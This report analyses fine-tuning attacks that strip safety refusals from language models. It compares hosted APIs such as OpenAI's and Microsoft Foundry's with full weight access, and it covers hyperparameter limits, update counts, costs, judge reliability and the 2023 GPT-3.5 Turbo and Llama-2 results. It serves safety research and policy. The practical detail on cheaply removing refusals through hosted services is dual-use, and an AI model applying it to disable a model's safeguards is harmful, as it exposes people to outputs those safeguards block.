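# What an attacker can do through a hosted fine-tuning API and what requires the model's weights

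## Access to a model's training, from a hosted job to a copy of the weights

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data or tasks. A fine-tuning attack uses it to make a language model comply with requests its developer trained it to refuse. Some companies sell fine-tuning as a hosted service. The customer uploads examples, the company trains the model on its own machines, and the customer can then use the result but never receives a copy of it. Other developers publish their models for download, and anyone with a copy can train it on their own hardware. Researchers have removed refusals from models by both routes. What more an attacker can do with a copy than through a hosted service depends on which parts of the training the host controls and on what counts as a successful attack.

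### What safety training changes

A model's weights are the numbers that training changes and that determine the model's behaviour. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 175 billion of them. The model uses its weights and the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and it writes an answer by sampling one token at a time. Developers train the weights in stages. Pretraining on a huge body of text gives the model its command of language and its knowledge, some of which is dangerous. Safety training comes later, uses far less data, and makes the model likely to refuse harmful requests.

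*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that safety training mainly changed the first few tokens of the answers to harmful requests in two open models, Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B. The paper compared the safety-trained and pretrained-only versions of each model, token by token, on the same harmful answers. Their predicted probabilities differed widely over the first few tokens and much less after that. On 330 harmful test instructions, the safety-trained Llama-2 opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. Forcing the pretrained-only Llama-2 to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced its rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1%.

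If refusal depends mostly on the first few tokens of a response, an attacker needs to change only those tokens' probabilities, which takes little training. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the safety-trained Llama-2 on 100 harmful instructions paired with harmful answers. The model answered 1.5% of the test instructions harmfully before this training, 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four, and 87.9% after six. A hundred examples could hardly have taught it the subject matter of 330 test instructions covering eleven kinds of misuse. It already had that knowledge from pretraining, and fine-tuning removed the refusals that kept the model from using it.

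A survey by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, cites evidence that fine-tuning often adds a thin "wrapper" around a model's capabilities and leaves the capabilities in place. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that even safeguards designed to withstand retraining leave harmful knowledge from pretraining in the weights.

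Teaching a model something dangerous that it did not already know is separate from training it not to refuse, and it costs more. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI distinguishes "anti-refusal training" from further training meant to make a model better at biology or cyberattacks. For the further training, OpenAI assumes an expert adversary with a computing budget in the millions of dollars.

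### One update, and the settings that govern it

Training repeats a single step many times. The trainer takes a batch of examples and computes the loss, a number that is high when the model's output is far from what the trainer wants. It then computes the gradient g, which gives for each weight the rate at which the loss rises as that weight rises. Every weight moves a little in the opposite direction:

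w' = w − ηg

Here w is the old value, w' the new one, and η the learning rate. If a weight is 0.50, its gradient is 2 and the learning rate is 0.01, the new value is 0.48. With a learning rate ten times as high, it would be 0.30. The batch size is the number of examples the trainer averages over to get g, and an epoch is one full pass through the training data. The Llama-2 run above used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 64. At that batch size, 100 examples make one batch of 64 and one of 36, so three epochs take six updates if the trainer keeps the smaller batch. Most real training uses an optimizer such as Adam, which rescales g for each weight based on earlier gradients, but these settings have the same roles.

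Learning rate, batch size and number of epochs are hyperparameters, the settings of a training run that affect how much the weights change. An attacker needs to change the weights enough to remove the model's refusals, but not so much that it ruins the model. A host can limit the change by fixing these settings, or by letting the customer adjust the learning rate only through a multiplier on the rate the host chose. This may not restrict an attacker much, since a small change to the weights was enough for Llama-2.

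The loss depends on the kind of fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce supplied answers to supplied prompts, so the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the supplied answer. Preference fine-tuning uses pairs of answers, with one in each pair marked as preferred. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced its common form, DPO, which uses a simple loss and no reinforcement learning. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model produces its own answers, a grader (a program or second model) scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more probable. Supervised fine-tuning is the easiest to run, and *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (2023) predicted that attackers with few resources would prefer it.

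A full-parameter update lets every weight change. For a large model this takes a great deal of memory, and many trainers use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, instead. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, froze each original weight matrix W and trained a small addition to it:

W' = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B is d by r and A is r by k, where the rank r is much smaller than d or k. If W is a square matrix with 12,288 rows, a size found in GPT-3, it has about 151 million entries, while B and A at rank 4 have 98,304 together. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unaltered model. At the end, the trainer can add BA to W and store the sum as an ordinary matrix.

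LoRA's update, BA, can shift W along only r independent directions, while a full-parameter update can change each entry independently. Raising the rank narrows the difference, and Hu and colleagues think that LoRA applied to all the matrices at full rank would be roughly as expressive as full fine-tuning. Hosts have reason to prefer a low rank because it reduces storage. In one GPT-3 configuration at rank 4, the part of the model specific to one customer shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, so a hundred customised models would take up about 354 gigabytes instead of 35 terabytes. Customers may not know which method a host uses. *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* noted that in 2023 OpenAI did not disclose whether its fine-tuning API trained all of a model's parameters.

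### Four levels of access

What an attacker can do depends on who controls the training data, the training settings, the loss function, the weights, and the machines that run the finished model and return its answers.

| Level of access | Training data | Settings | Loss function | Weights | Serving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
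| Hosted job | Attacker, subject to the host's screening | Host, except the few it exposes | Host; the attacker picks a method and may supply a grader | Host | Host |
| Hosted training loop | Attacker | Mostly attacker | Attacker | Host, unless it permits downloads | Host, unless it permits downloads |
| Full weight access | Attacker | Attacker | Attacker | Attacker | Attacker |

With prompts only, the attacker trains nothing and has to find wording that gets past the refusals.

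A hosted job runs through a fine-tuning API. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes how this worked when OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to customers for fine-tuning. The company kept the weights hidden, trained on the uploaded data in its own environment, and gave the customer an address for querying the new model. The researchers could control only the number of epochs; hosts have since exposed a few more settings, within ranges they choose. The host also runs the model after training, so it can still block an answer or close an account long after the job has ended. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists content filters and user monitoring among the safeguards for a deployed model, and both still work on a model whose refusals have been removed.

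In a hosted training loop, the customer writes the training procedure step by step and the host supplies the hardware. Thinking Machines' *Tinker* does this for open models. The customer's short program holds the data, the loss function and the loop, and requests each gradient and each update from the host separately. The updates use Adam, according to the company's reference page for its *TrainingClient*. They are limited to LoRA, which the company believes does as well as full fine-tuning for many purposes. Tinker is an awkward fit for its row of the table because the models are already public and customers can download the weights they have trained, then use them outside the host's oversight. A purer case would be a loop around a closed model with no downloads, where the attacker could choose the loss freely but the host would still see every answer.

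Someone with full weight access has a copy of the model that they can read, change and run without the developer. According to *A Few Steps Further* (2026), an attacker with this access controls the training data, objective, optimizer, learning-rate schedule and number of updates. The attacker can also edit the weights without training. An open release gives everyone the same control that a thief gets by stealing the weights.

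Earlier schemes classify access differently. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, ranks the ways a developer can release a system in six levels, from fully closed to fully open. Cloud and API access form a single level, so the scheme does not separate customers who may train a model from those who may only send prompts. Li and colleagues do classify attackers by access to fine-tuning, in four types. Their "white-box parameter access" is full weight access, and their "black-box fine-tuning interface", where the attacker can only upload data and observe outputs, is the hosted job. In the other two types, an outsider harms somebody else's model by slipping bad examples into the victim's training data or by publishing a poisoned LoRA add-on for others to download. The victim does the fine-tuning in those cases, whereas a hosted-job customer who wants a harmful model is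 the attacker. Their survey leaves out prompt attacks because they change no weights. It also has no category for the hosted training loop, whose user designs the loss but may not hold the model.

Peter Henderson, a co-author of the GPT-3.5 Turbo study, wrote in Stanford HAI's *Can Foundation Models Be Safe When Adversaries Can Customize Them?* (2023) that once a company lets customers fine-tune a closed model, the risks come to resemble those of an openly released one. This is true for attacks like the one he cited as evidence, which needed little more than control of the training data, but not for attacks that depend on an unusual loss function, a long run at a chosen learning rate or a direct edit of the weights.

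### How researchers count a success

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers, as judged by a stated method. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write it for n requests with up to K attempts at each:

ASR = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[J(qᵢ, yᵢₜ) = 1 for some t ≤ K]

Here qᵢ is a request, yᵢₜ is the model's answer on attempt t, and J is the judge, which returns 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. The bracket equals 1 if any attempt succeeds. Researchers choose the requests, the judge and K, and each choice can change the result substantially.

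The choice of judge can change the measured success rate the most. Nguyen and colleagues tested a prompting attack that translates requests into languages with little training data, and scored it on three small open models. The score was 96.0% with a keyword judge, which counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, and 62.7% with a trained classifier. It was 2.7% with a language model following a written rubric, which gives zero to refusals and rates other answers for how specific and convincing they are. Disagreement between judges does not show which is wrong, but the researchers also read the answers from one of the models and found that 31 of 50 merely translated the request back into English.

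Better judges also make mistakes. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six of them with human labels on 330 answers, 73 of which people had marked as real successes. The judge from JailbreakBench, which asks a language model for a single overall verdict, was right on 85.5% of the answers, but only 64.7% of those it flagged were successes. These figures imply that it flagged about 85 answers, about 30 of them wrongly, and missed 18 successes. The measured success rate would be 26%, close to the true rate of 22% only because the two kinds of error partly cancel.

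They need not cancel elsewhere. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the expected result for one attempt per request, where α is the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR the share of failures that it passes as successes:

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In the paper's worked example, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. Because the judge's errors are distributed differently for the two systems, the measured rates are 60% and 46%. The paper excludes fine-tuning attacks because they need a different setup, but the arithmetic applies to any model that a judge scores. Even before-and-after figures from a single study therefore call for some care, since retraining changes the style of a model's answers, which may change the judge's error rate.

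Repeated attempts inflate the success rate in a different way. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. At p = 0.01, that is 1% for one attempt and about 60% for ninety. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison in which one method scored 89% with 392 answers per request to choose from, while the other scored 31% with one.

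Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts on which models scored between 31% and 52% without any attack. Some asked for things like tips on using adult dating apps. The researchers judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten prompts on political activities.

Qi and colleagues built a more careful test set in 2023, with 30 instructions in each of 11 categories drawn from Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5, and their "harmfulness rate" is the share of answers that scored 5. The 2024 Llama-2 experiment used the same test set and evaluation method, so its 87.9% can reasonably be compared with their figures, but not with an 88% that someone else obtained by keyword matching on other requests.

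A poorly executed fine-tuning run can ruin a model, a risk that prompting attacks mostly avoid. The ruined model may produce gibberish, which a keyword judge will count as a successful attack because it contains no refusal phrases. *A Few Steps Further* therefore defines the attacker's goal as a model that complies with harmful requests and keeps its general ability, so a success rate needs to be reported with a capability score for the same retrained model.

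## OpenAI's fine-tuning API: what the customer sets and what the company keeps

OpenAI launched its self-serve fine-tuning API for GPT-3.5 in August 2023 and later reported that thousands of organizations had trained hundreds of thousands of models with it. OpenAI hosts the training jobs and is now closing the service in stages. The documentation still gives the range of each setting, and those ranges let a customer do a great deal of training on very little data.

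### From training file to served model

The customer writes the training file. In a supervised job, each line holds one example, a conversation containing the answers the model should learn to give. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of ten examples and recommends starting with 50. Neither that guide nor OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* gives a maximum. An example for the GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o models can be up to 65,536 tokens long, and OpenAI cuts the end off longer ones. If a conversation contains several answers, the customer can mark any of them with a 0, which keeps it as context but excludes it from the loss.

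After uploading the file, the customer creates a job that names the file, a base model and a training method. The base model can be one the customer has already fine-tuned. The customer may also upload a separate file of validation examples. OpenAI does not train on these but reports how well the model predicts them during training.

OpenAI's *Create fine-tuning job* reference page lists the stages of a job. OpenAI validates the files, queues the job and runs it. The job then succeeds or fails, unless someone cancels it. OpenAI saves a checkpoint, a complete copy of the model, at the end of every epoch and keeps those from the last three epochs. The company offers them for cases where a model improves early in training and then begins to memorise its examples. They would also help an attacker whose run had damaged the model, but only if the damage came late. After a 50-epoch run, for example,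 the earliest checkpoint available is from epoch 48.

OpenAI tests the finished model for harmful behaviour and can block the model. Otherwise, the customer receives a name for the model to use in requests to OpenAI's ordinary APIs. OpenAI told customers in *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) that their fine-tuned models "remain entirely under your control". That control covers the customer's data and the use of the model, but the customer gets no copy of the weights and so cannot run the model elsewhere or keep it after OpenAI withdraws it.

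### The settings and their ranges

A supervised job has three hyperparameters: the number of epochs (1 to 50), the batch size (1 to 256), and the learning-rate multiplier, which must be above zero and has no stated maximum. If the customer does not set these, OpenAI chooses values based on the size of the dataset. The company recommends starting with those defaults and adding one or two epochs if the model does not follow the training data closely enough. The limits allow far more training than this advice would require.

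The customer can also supply a seed, a whole number from 0 to 2,147,483,647 that fixes the random choices in a run. Two jobs with the same seed and settings should give the same model, though OpenAI warns of rare exceptions. A customer who changes one setting and keeps the seed can therefore be fairly confident that the setting caused any difference, though the seed itself does not make training go further.

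Preference fine-tuning has the same three hyperparameters and adds beta, which must be above 0 and at most 2. Beta governs how far the model needs to depart from its starting point to satisfy the training data. Take a prompt with a preferred answer and a rejected one. Let m be the increase in the log-probability of the preferred answer since training began, minus the increase for the rejected answer. The DPO loss on that pair is

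loss = −log σ(βm), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Before training, m is 0 and the loss is about 0.69 for any β. The loss falls to 0.1 when βm reaches about 2.25, which requires an m of about 1.1 at β = 2 and about 22.5 at β = 0.1. Training with a low β therefore keeps changing the model long after training with a high β would have almost stopped. OpenAI describes the same effect as a penalty that grows with β for departing from the reference model.

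Reinforcement fine-tuning has the same three basic hyperparameters. The customer also supplies a grader and can set how much compute the service uses to explore possible answers, how often it evaluates the model, and the model's reasoning effort.

### How many updates a job can make

Suppose a job has N examples, a batch size of B and E epochs. It makes

updates = ⌈N/B⌉ × E

The brackets mean rounding up, because the last batch of an epoch may be smaller than the others. Rounding up assumes that this smaller batch is used, but OpenAI does not document whether the trainer uses it or drops it.

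| Examples | Batch size | Epochs | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 256 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 50 | 500 |
| 100 | 64 | 3 | 6 |
| 5,000 | 256 | 1 | 20 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 50 | 250,000 |

The smallest dataset that OpenAI accepts, ten examples, can produce one update or 500, depending on two settings that the customer chooses. Ten examples can therefore produce 25 times as many updates as 5,000 examples with different settings. The row with 100 examples matches the Llama-2 experiment in the previous section, where six updates removed most of the model's refusals.

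Limiting the size of the dataset does not by itself limit training. A host would also have to restrict the number of updates and the learning rate, and it would have trouble setting those limits low enough to stop an attack. A legitimate customer who follows OpenAI's advice and starts with 50 examples makes 50 updates in a single epoch at batch size 1. These are not equivalent to 50 updates in the Llama-2 run, because each one averages over far fewer examples. Still, a limit of five updates would make the service nearly useless, and Llama-2 was already answering most of the harmful test instructions after four.

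A small dataset limits what a model can learn. Five hundred updates on the same ten examples teach a model less than 500 updates on fresh ones, because it soon memorises the ten. Once it assigns their answers a probability close to 1, the gradient is close to zero and further training changes little. This would seriously hinder someone trying to teach a model a new branch of chemistry, but it matters much less to someone who only wants to remove refusals.

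The number of updates is also only part of how far the weights can move. With an optimizer such as Adam, a single update usually moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate. If the host's base rate is η₀, the customer's multiplier is k and the job makes U updates, then a weight can travel at most roughly

k × η₀ × U

At an illustrative base learning rate of 10⁻⁵, 500 updates could move a weight by up to 0.005 with a multiplier of 1 and up to 0.05 with a multiplier of 10. OpenAI publishes limits on epochs and batch size, but not the base rate or an upper limit on the multiplier. Its servers may well reject extreme values, but the published limits don't cap the total change a customer can make. The practical limit is the point at which a high learning rate ruins the model.

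The limit of 50 epochs applies only to a single job. A customer can start a new job from a model they trained earlier, so two jobs in a row on ten examples could make 1,000 updates. But OpenAI tests the model at the end of each job, so splitting a long run in two gives the company a second chance to stop it.

Price is not much of a barrier at this scale. When OpenAI launched fine-tuning for GPT-4o in August 2024, it charged $25 per million training tokens. If OpenAI bills for every pass through the data, training on ten 500-token examples for 50 epochs uses 250,000 tokens and costs $6.25. In the first weeks, OpenAI gave every organization a million free training tokens a day, which would have covered the whole job.

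### What OpenAI keeps

The request that creates a job has no field for the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule, the base learning rate, the loss function or which weights to train. OpenAI decides all of these and keeps the trained weights. Some of these restrictions barely hinder an attacker, while others rule out whole kinds of attack.

Hiding the base learning rate falls into the first group, because a customer can run several jobs with different multipliers and compare the results. The same goes for the schedule, the rule by which the learning rate changes during a run. If the host lowers the rate steadily to zero, the steps add up to about half of what they would at a constant rate, and a multiplier of 2 makes up the difference. No setting compensates for a fixed optimizer, but an attacker who only wants to remove refusals hardly needs an unusual one.

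The fixed loss function is more restrictive. A customer can choose among the three methods, exclude particular answers from a supervised loss, set beta for preference training or supply a grader for reinforcement training, but cannot write a new loss. Someone with the weights could, for example, train on harmful answers while penalizing any change in the model's predictions on ordinary text, to preserve its general ability. An attacker using the API can only approximate that penalty by choosing what goes into the training file.

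OpenAI's documentation also does not specify, and did not in 2023, whether a job changes all of the model's weights or trains a LoRA update. Microsoft sells fine-tuning of several of the same models and openly uses LoRA. OpenAI plausibly does too, but the two companies run separate services and could have made different choices. Without knowing which method OpenAI uses, a customer does not know how large a change the service can make to the model, whatever learning rate they choose.

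None of the settings substitutes for access to the model's weights, which OpenAI keeps. Without them, an attacker cannot examine the model's internal workings, edit it directly or run it where OpenAI can't monitor it. OpenAI also holds the training file and knows which organization owns the job. According to its 2024 announcement, it continuously runs automated safety evaluations on fine-tuned models and monitors how customers use them.

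### The same models at Microsoft

Microsoft offers fine-tuning in Microsoft Foundry, its cloud platform for building applications on AI models. Microsoft's guide *Customize a model with fine-tuning* describes a job much like OpenAI's, with the same three hyperparameters, an optional seed and the same minimum of ten examples. The table compares OpenAI's documented controls with those in the May 2026 version of the guide.

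| Control | OpenAI | Microsoft Foundry |
|---|---|---|
| Epochs | 1 to 50 | Whole number; no range stated |
| Batch size | 1 to 256 | Up to 256; default is 0.2% of the examples |
| Learning rate | Multiplier above 0; no stated maximum | Multiplier on the pretraining rate; 0.02 to 0.2 suggested |
| Weights trained | Not stated | LoRA update; rank not stated |
| Minimum data | 10 examples | 10 examples |
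| Maximum data | No limit stated on the number of examples; 65,536 tokens each | Each file under 512 MB |
| Checkpoints kept | Last three epochs | Three most recent |

Microsoft is more open than OpenAI about the base learning rate. Its multiplier applies to the rate the developer used in pretraining, so a value of 0.1 means training at a tenth of that rate. The guide does not give the pretraining rate, so the customer knows the fine-tuning rate only relative to it.

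The default batch size is 0.2% of the dataset, up to a maximum of 256, so any dataset of between 500 and 128,000 examples produces about 500 updates per epoch unless the customer changes the default. For example, 1,000 examples give batches of two, and 100,000 give batches of 200. Below 500 examples, the formula gives less than one example per batch. The service presumably rounds this up to one, in which case every example produces its own update.

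The file size limit is too high to restrict an attacker. If each example takes up two kilobytes, a file just under 512 MB holds about 256,000 examples, more than a thousand times the number in the Llama-2 experiment.

Microsoft also tells customers that ten examples are too few to influence a model's answers noticeably, and recommends hundreds or thousands. That may be sound advice for teaching a model a new task with the default settings. But removing refusals takes much less training than most tasks that customers pay for, so the advice doesn't show that small datasets are safe.

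### The closure of OpenAI's service

On 7 May 2026, OpenAI stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organizations that had never run one. On 2 July, it also stopped accepting them from organizations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create jobs until 6 January 2027. Customers can keep using their fine-tuned models until OpenAI shuts down the underlying base models.

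*OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes the email in which OpenAI explained the decision to developers. OpenAI wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than earlier ones did and that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster", so fewer customers need fine-tuning. The quoted passages do not mention misuse. The closure will end attacks through this API, but it is weak evidence that OpenAI considered the attacks a reason to close it.

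By then the models customers could fine-tune were already some way behind the company's best. The August 2026 version of OpenAI's *Model optimization* listed GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano for supervised and preference fine-tuning, GPT-4o for training on images, and o4-mini for reinforcement fine-tuning. It listed no GPT-5 models, and Sawers reports that OpenAI will not add any models during the wind-down.

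The list has since become shorter. OpenAI's *Deprecations* set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 nano, o4-mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and its mid-November schedule no longer lists those shutdowns as pending. Of the models in the August list, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o remain. None of them is listed for reinforcement fine-tuning, for which o4-mini was the only listed model. It is unclear whether GPT-4o mini is still available, because OpenAI's API reference names it as a base model but also names GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose fine-tuned versions were due to shut down in October.

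OpenAI later announced, on 14 October 2026, that it would shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, together with their fine-tuned versions, on 14 January 2027. The final stage of the closure will therefore make little difference, since a customer who trains a model just before the deadline of 6 January will be able to use it for about eight days. OpenAI says that some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date.

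Microsoft will keep training and serving several of these models for longer. In a Foundry blog post, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), the company promised existing customers that training on those two models would continue until at least the end of September 2026. By June, Microsoft had moved that date to April 2027 and made similar commitments for four other models.

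| Model | OpenAI stops serving fine-tuned versions | Microsoft trains for existing customers until at least | Microsoft stops serving fine-tuned versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | 14 January 2027 | 1 April 2027 | 1 October 2027 |
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | 14 January 2027 | 14 April 2027 | 14 October 2027 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 23 October 2026 | 14 April 2027 | 14 October 2027 |
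| o4-mini | 23 October 2026 | 16 April 2027 | 16 October 2027 |

The extension covers only existing customers. For everyone else, training ends when Microsoft retires the base model, and the June schedule put those retirements between 1 and 16 October 2026. Microsoft was still expanding parts of the service in April, when it made o4-mini training available from more than 13 regions at lower prices (Microsoft, 2026). Its guide also lists reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 as a private preview, which would give selected customers a newer model to train than any on OpenAI's own list.

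The closure limits who can fine-tune OpenAI's models through a hosted service, but it doesn't change the settings they can use. An attacker now needs an organization account that already has a history of fine-tuning, either at OpenAI or at Microsoft. Other companies still offer tuning of closed models, with Google offering Gemini through Vertex AI, according to Sawers, and Amazon offering Anthropic's Claude through Bedrock. Microsoft's guide also lists some open models in public preview, including Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and gpt-oss-20b. Restrictions on those jobs protect only Microsoft's service, because anyone can download the same weights and train them elsewhere.

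## GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2 in 2023: the same attack at two levels of access

In 2023, Qi and colleagues attacked GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's API, where the only training setting they could change was the number of epochs. They ran the same attacks on Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, whose weights they could download. Both models stopped refusing most of the requests they had refused before, and the researchers needed little more than control over the training data.

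### The design

The study assumed an attacker who writes the training data and otherwise uses whatever training method the vendor recommends or enforces. On Llama-2, the researchers trained every weight with AdamW, a common optimizer. For the two deliberate attacks, they used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 10. They did not write a special loss function or edit the weights directly. The study therefore compares a hosted job with ordinary fine-tuning of a downloaded model, which is far from the worst that someone with the weights could do.

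The researchers used three kinds of training data:

- **Harmful examples.** They took 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests with harmful answers from a public collection of conversations in which people had tried to make a model misbehave. None of these requests appeared in the test set.
- **Obedience examples.** They wrote ten conversations that contained nothing harmful but trained the model to put following instructions first.
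- **Ordinary data.** They used Alpaca and Dolly, two public datasets of everyday instructions and answers, with about 50,000 and 14,624 examples. They had first removed the examples related to safety, to imitate a customer who takes no precautions. Llama-2 also received a dataset of instructions about images.

The researchers used the 330 harmful instructions and the GPT-4 judge described earlier, and compared the judge's scores with human ratings on 400 answers. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.54 on the five-point scale. It rose to 0.79 when they reduced the scores to harmful or harmless, with a threshold at 3. The harmfulness rate counts only answers that scored 5, so the 0.79 does not quite measure how reliable that rate is.

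### Results on the two models

The table gives the harmfulness rate before and after training. The starting rates vary because each dataset came with its own system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message), which the researchers also used in testing.

| Training data | Epochs | GPT-3.5 Turbo, through the API | Llama-2-7B-Chat, with the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 5 | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
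| 50 harmful examples | 5 | 1.8% → 87.0% | 0.3% → 80.3% |
| 100 harmful examples | 5 | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 obedience examples | 3 | 0% → 7.3% | 0% → 54.2% |
| 10 obedience examples | 5 | 0% → 49.1% | 0% → 72.1% |
| 10 obedience examples | 10 | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca | 1 | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 1 | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, was enough to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. The attacker controlled only the training data and the number of epochs. OpenAI had a moderation system for training data at the time, but as far as the researchers could tell, none of their attacks triggered it, so the data was in effect unscreened.

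GPT-3.5 Turbo still refused most requests after three epochs of fine-tuning on the obedience examples, but answered most after ten. The researchers found that the number of epochs mattered little with harmful examples.

Fine-tuning Llama-2 for five epochs on ten examples at batch size 10 takes five updates. Going from 10 to 50 harmful examples increased the harmfulness rate from 50.0% to 80.3% but also increased the number of updates from 5 to 25. The experiment does not separate the effect of more varied data from that of longer training.

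GPT-3.5 Turbo kept most of its general ability after the attacks. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of general ability scored from 1 to 10, fell from 8.00 to 7.46 after training on 100 harmful examples, or to 6.62 after ten epochs on the obedience examples. One epoch on Alpaca, with no attack, lowered it to 6.68.

### What the weights added

After training on harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered more of the test instructions than Llama-2 at every dataset size, even though the attacker held Llama-2's weights. The difference may not come from the type of access, because the models also differed in their original safety training, and OpenAI's hidden settings may have differed from those used on Llama-2. The order reversed on AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, where a keyword judge measured success rates of 95.6% for Llama-2 and 85.0% for GPT-3.5 Turbo after training on 100 harmful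 examples.

Having Llama-2's weights let the researchers choose the training method. They repeated the attacks with three methods that train only a small added component, and tuned the settings of each.

| Method | 100 harmful examples | 10 obedience examples |
|---|---|---|
| Full-parameter update | 80.0% | 72.1% |
| LoRA | 80.6% | 67.3% |
| LLaMA-Adapter | 67.6% | 13.9% |
| Prefix tuning | 42.4% | 0% |

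LoRA worked as well for the attacker as full-parameter training on the harmful examples, and nearly as well on the others. Limiting customers to LoRA updates is therefore unlikely to preserve refusals on its own. Prefix tuning, which adds trainable vectors ahead of the input without changing the original weights, was much less effective.

The LoRA result depends on settings the researchers chose themselves. They used a learning rate of 10⁻³, twenty times the rate in the full-parameter run, and trained on the harmful examples for ten epochs instead of five. LoRA usually needs a higher learning rate, so this one was not excessive, but a host that fixed a much lower rate might have seen less damage.

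An attacker with the weights can also leave out anything a host might add to the training data, such as examples of safe behaviour. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 such examples into the 100 harmful ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate after training was 23.0% instead of 91.8%. A host can add these examples to every customer's fine-tuning job.

Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief based on the study, concluded that bypassing the safeguards was "just as easy and affordable" for closed models as for open ones. The 2023 results support this only for removing refusals, and only when the host's screening catches nothing.

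### Learning rate, batch size and epochs

Qi and colleagues tested the training settings on the Alpaca dataset, where the loss of safety was moderate and could rise or fall. They trained Llama-2 for one epoch at two learning rates and four batch sizes. The table gives the harmfulness rate after training. Before training, the rate was 0.3%.

| Learning rate | Batch size 16 | Batch size 32 | Batch size 64 | Batch size 128 |
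|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 23.6% | 20.6% | 15.8% | 16.1% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 46.4% | 37.9% | 31.5% | 34.2% |

Multiplying the learning rate by 2.5 roughly doubled the harmfulness rate at every batch size. Smaller batches also led to higher harmfulness rates, except that the rate was slightly higher at 128 than at 64. Batch size and the number of updates changed together, since one epoch on 50,000 examples takes about 390 updates at a batch size of 128 and 3,125 at 16.

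Eight times as many updates did less damage than a learning rate 2.5 times as high. The product of learning rate and number of updates is therefore a poor predictor of how many refusals a model will lose. One likely reason is that gradients from small batches are noisy, so many of the extra updates cancel out.

Training for more epochs on Alpaca did not make the models more harmful. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate was 31.8% after one epoch, 27.3% after three and 23.0% after five. Llama-2's rates were 16.1%, 16.7% and 13.0%. Qi and colleagues suggest that the models had begun to overfit the training data and so gave poorer answers to harmful requests, which the judge would score as less harmful.

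Their 2024 experiment on Llama-2 also suggests that an attacker gains little from long training. The model reached 87.9% after six updates at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. The 2023 run on 100 harmful examples used 50 updates at 5 × 10⁻⁵ and reached 80.0% on the same test.

### How much the seed changes the result

Most of these figures come from a single training run. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured how much such results vary when nothing important changes. They trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Dolly and on an equal-sized subset of Alpaca, using LoRA with a fixed learning rate and batch size. They ran each job with five random seeds and saved the model after each of five epochs, which gave 100 checkpoints. A variant of the experiment on the Llama model gave another 50. They tested the checkpoints on SORRY-Bench,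 a set of 440 unsafe requests.

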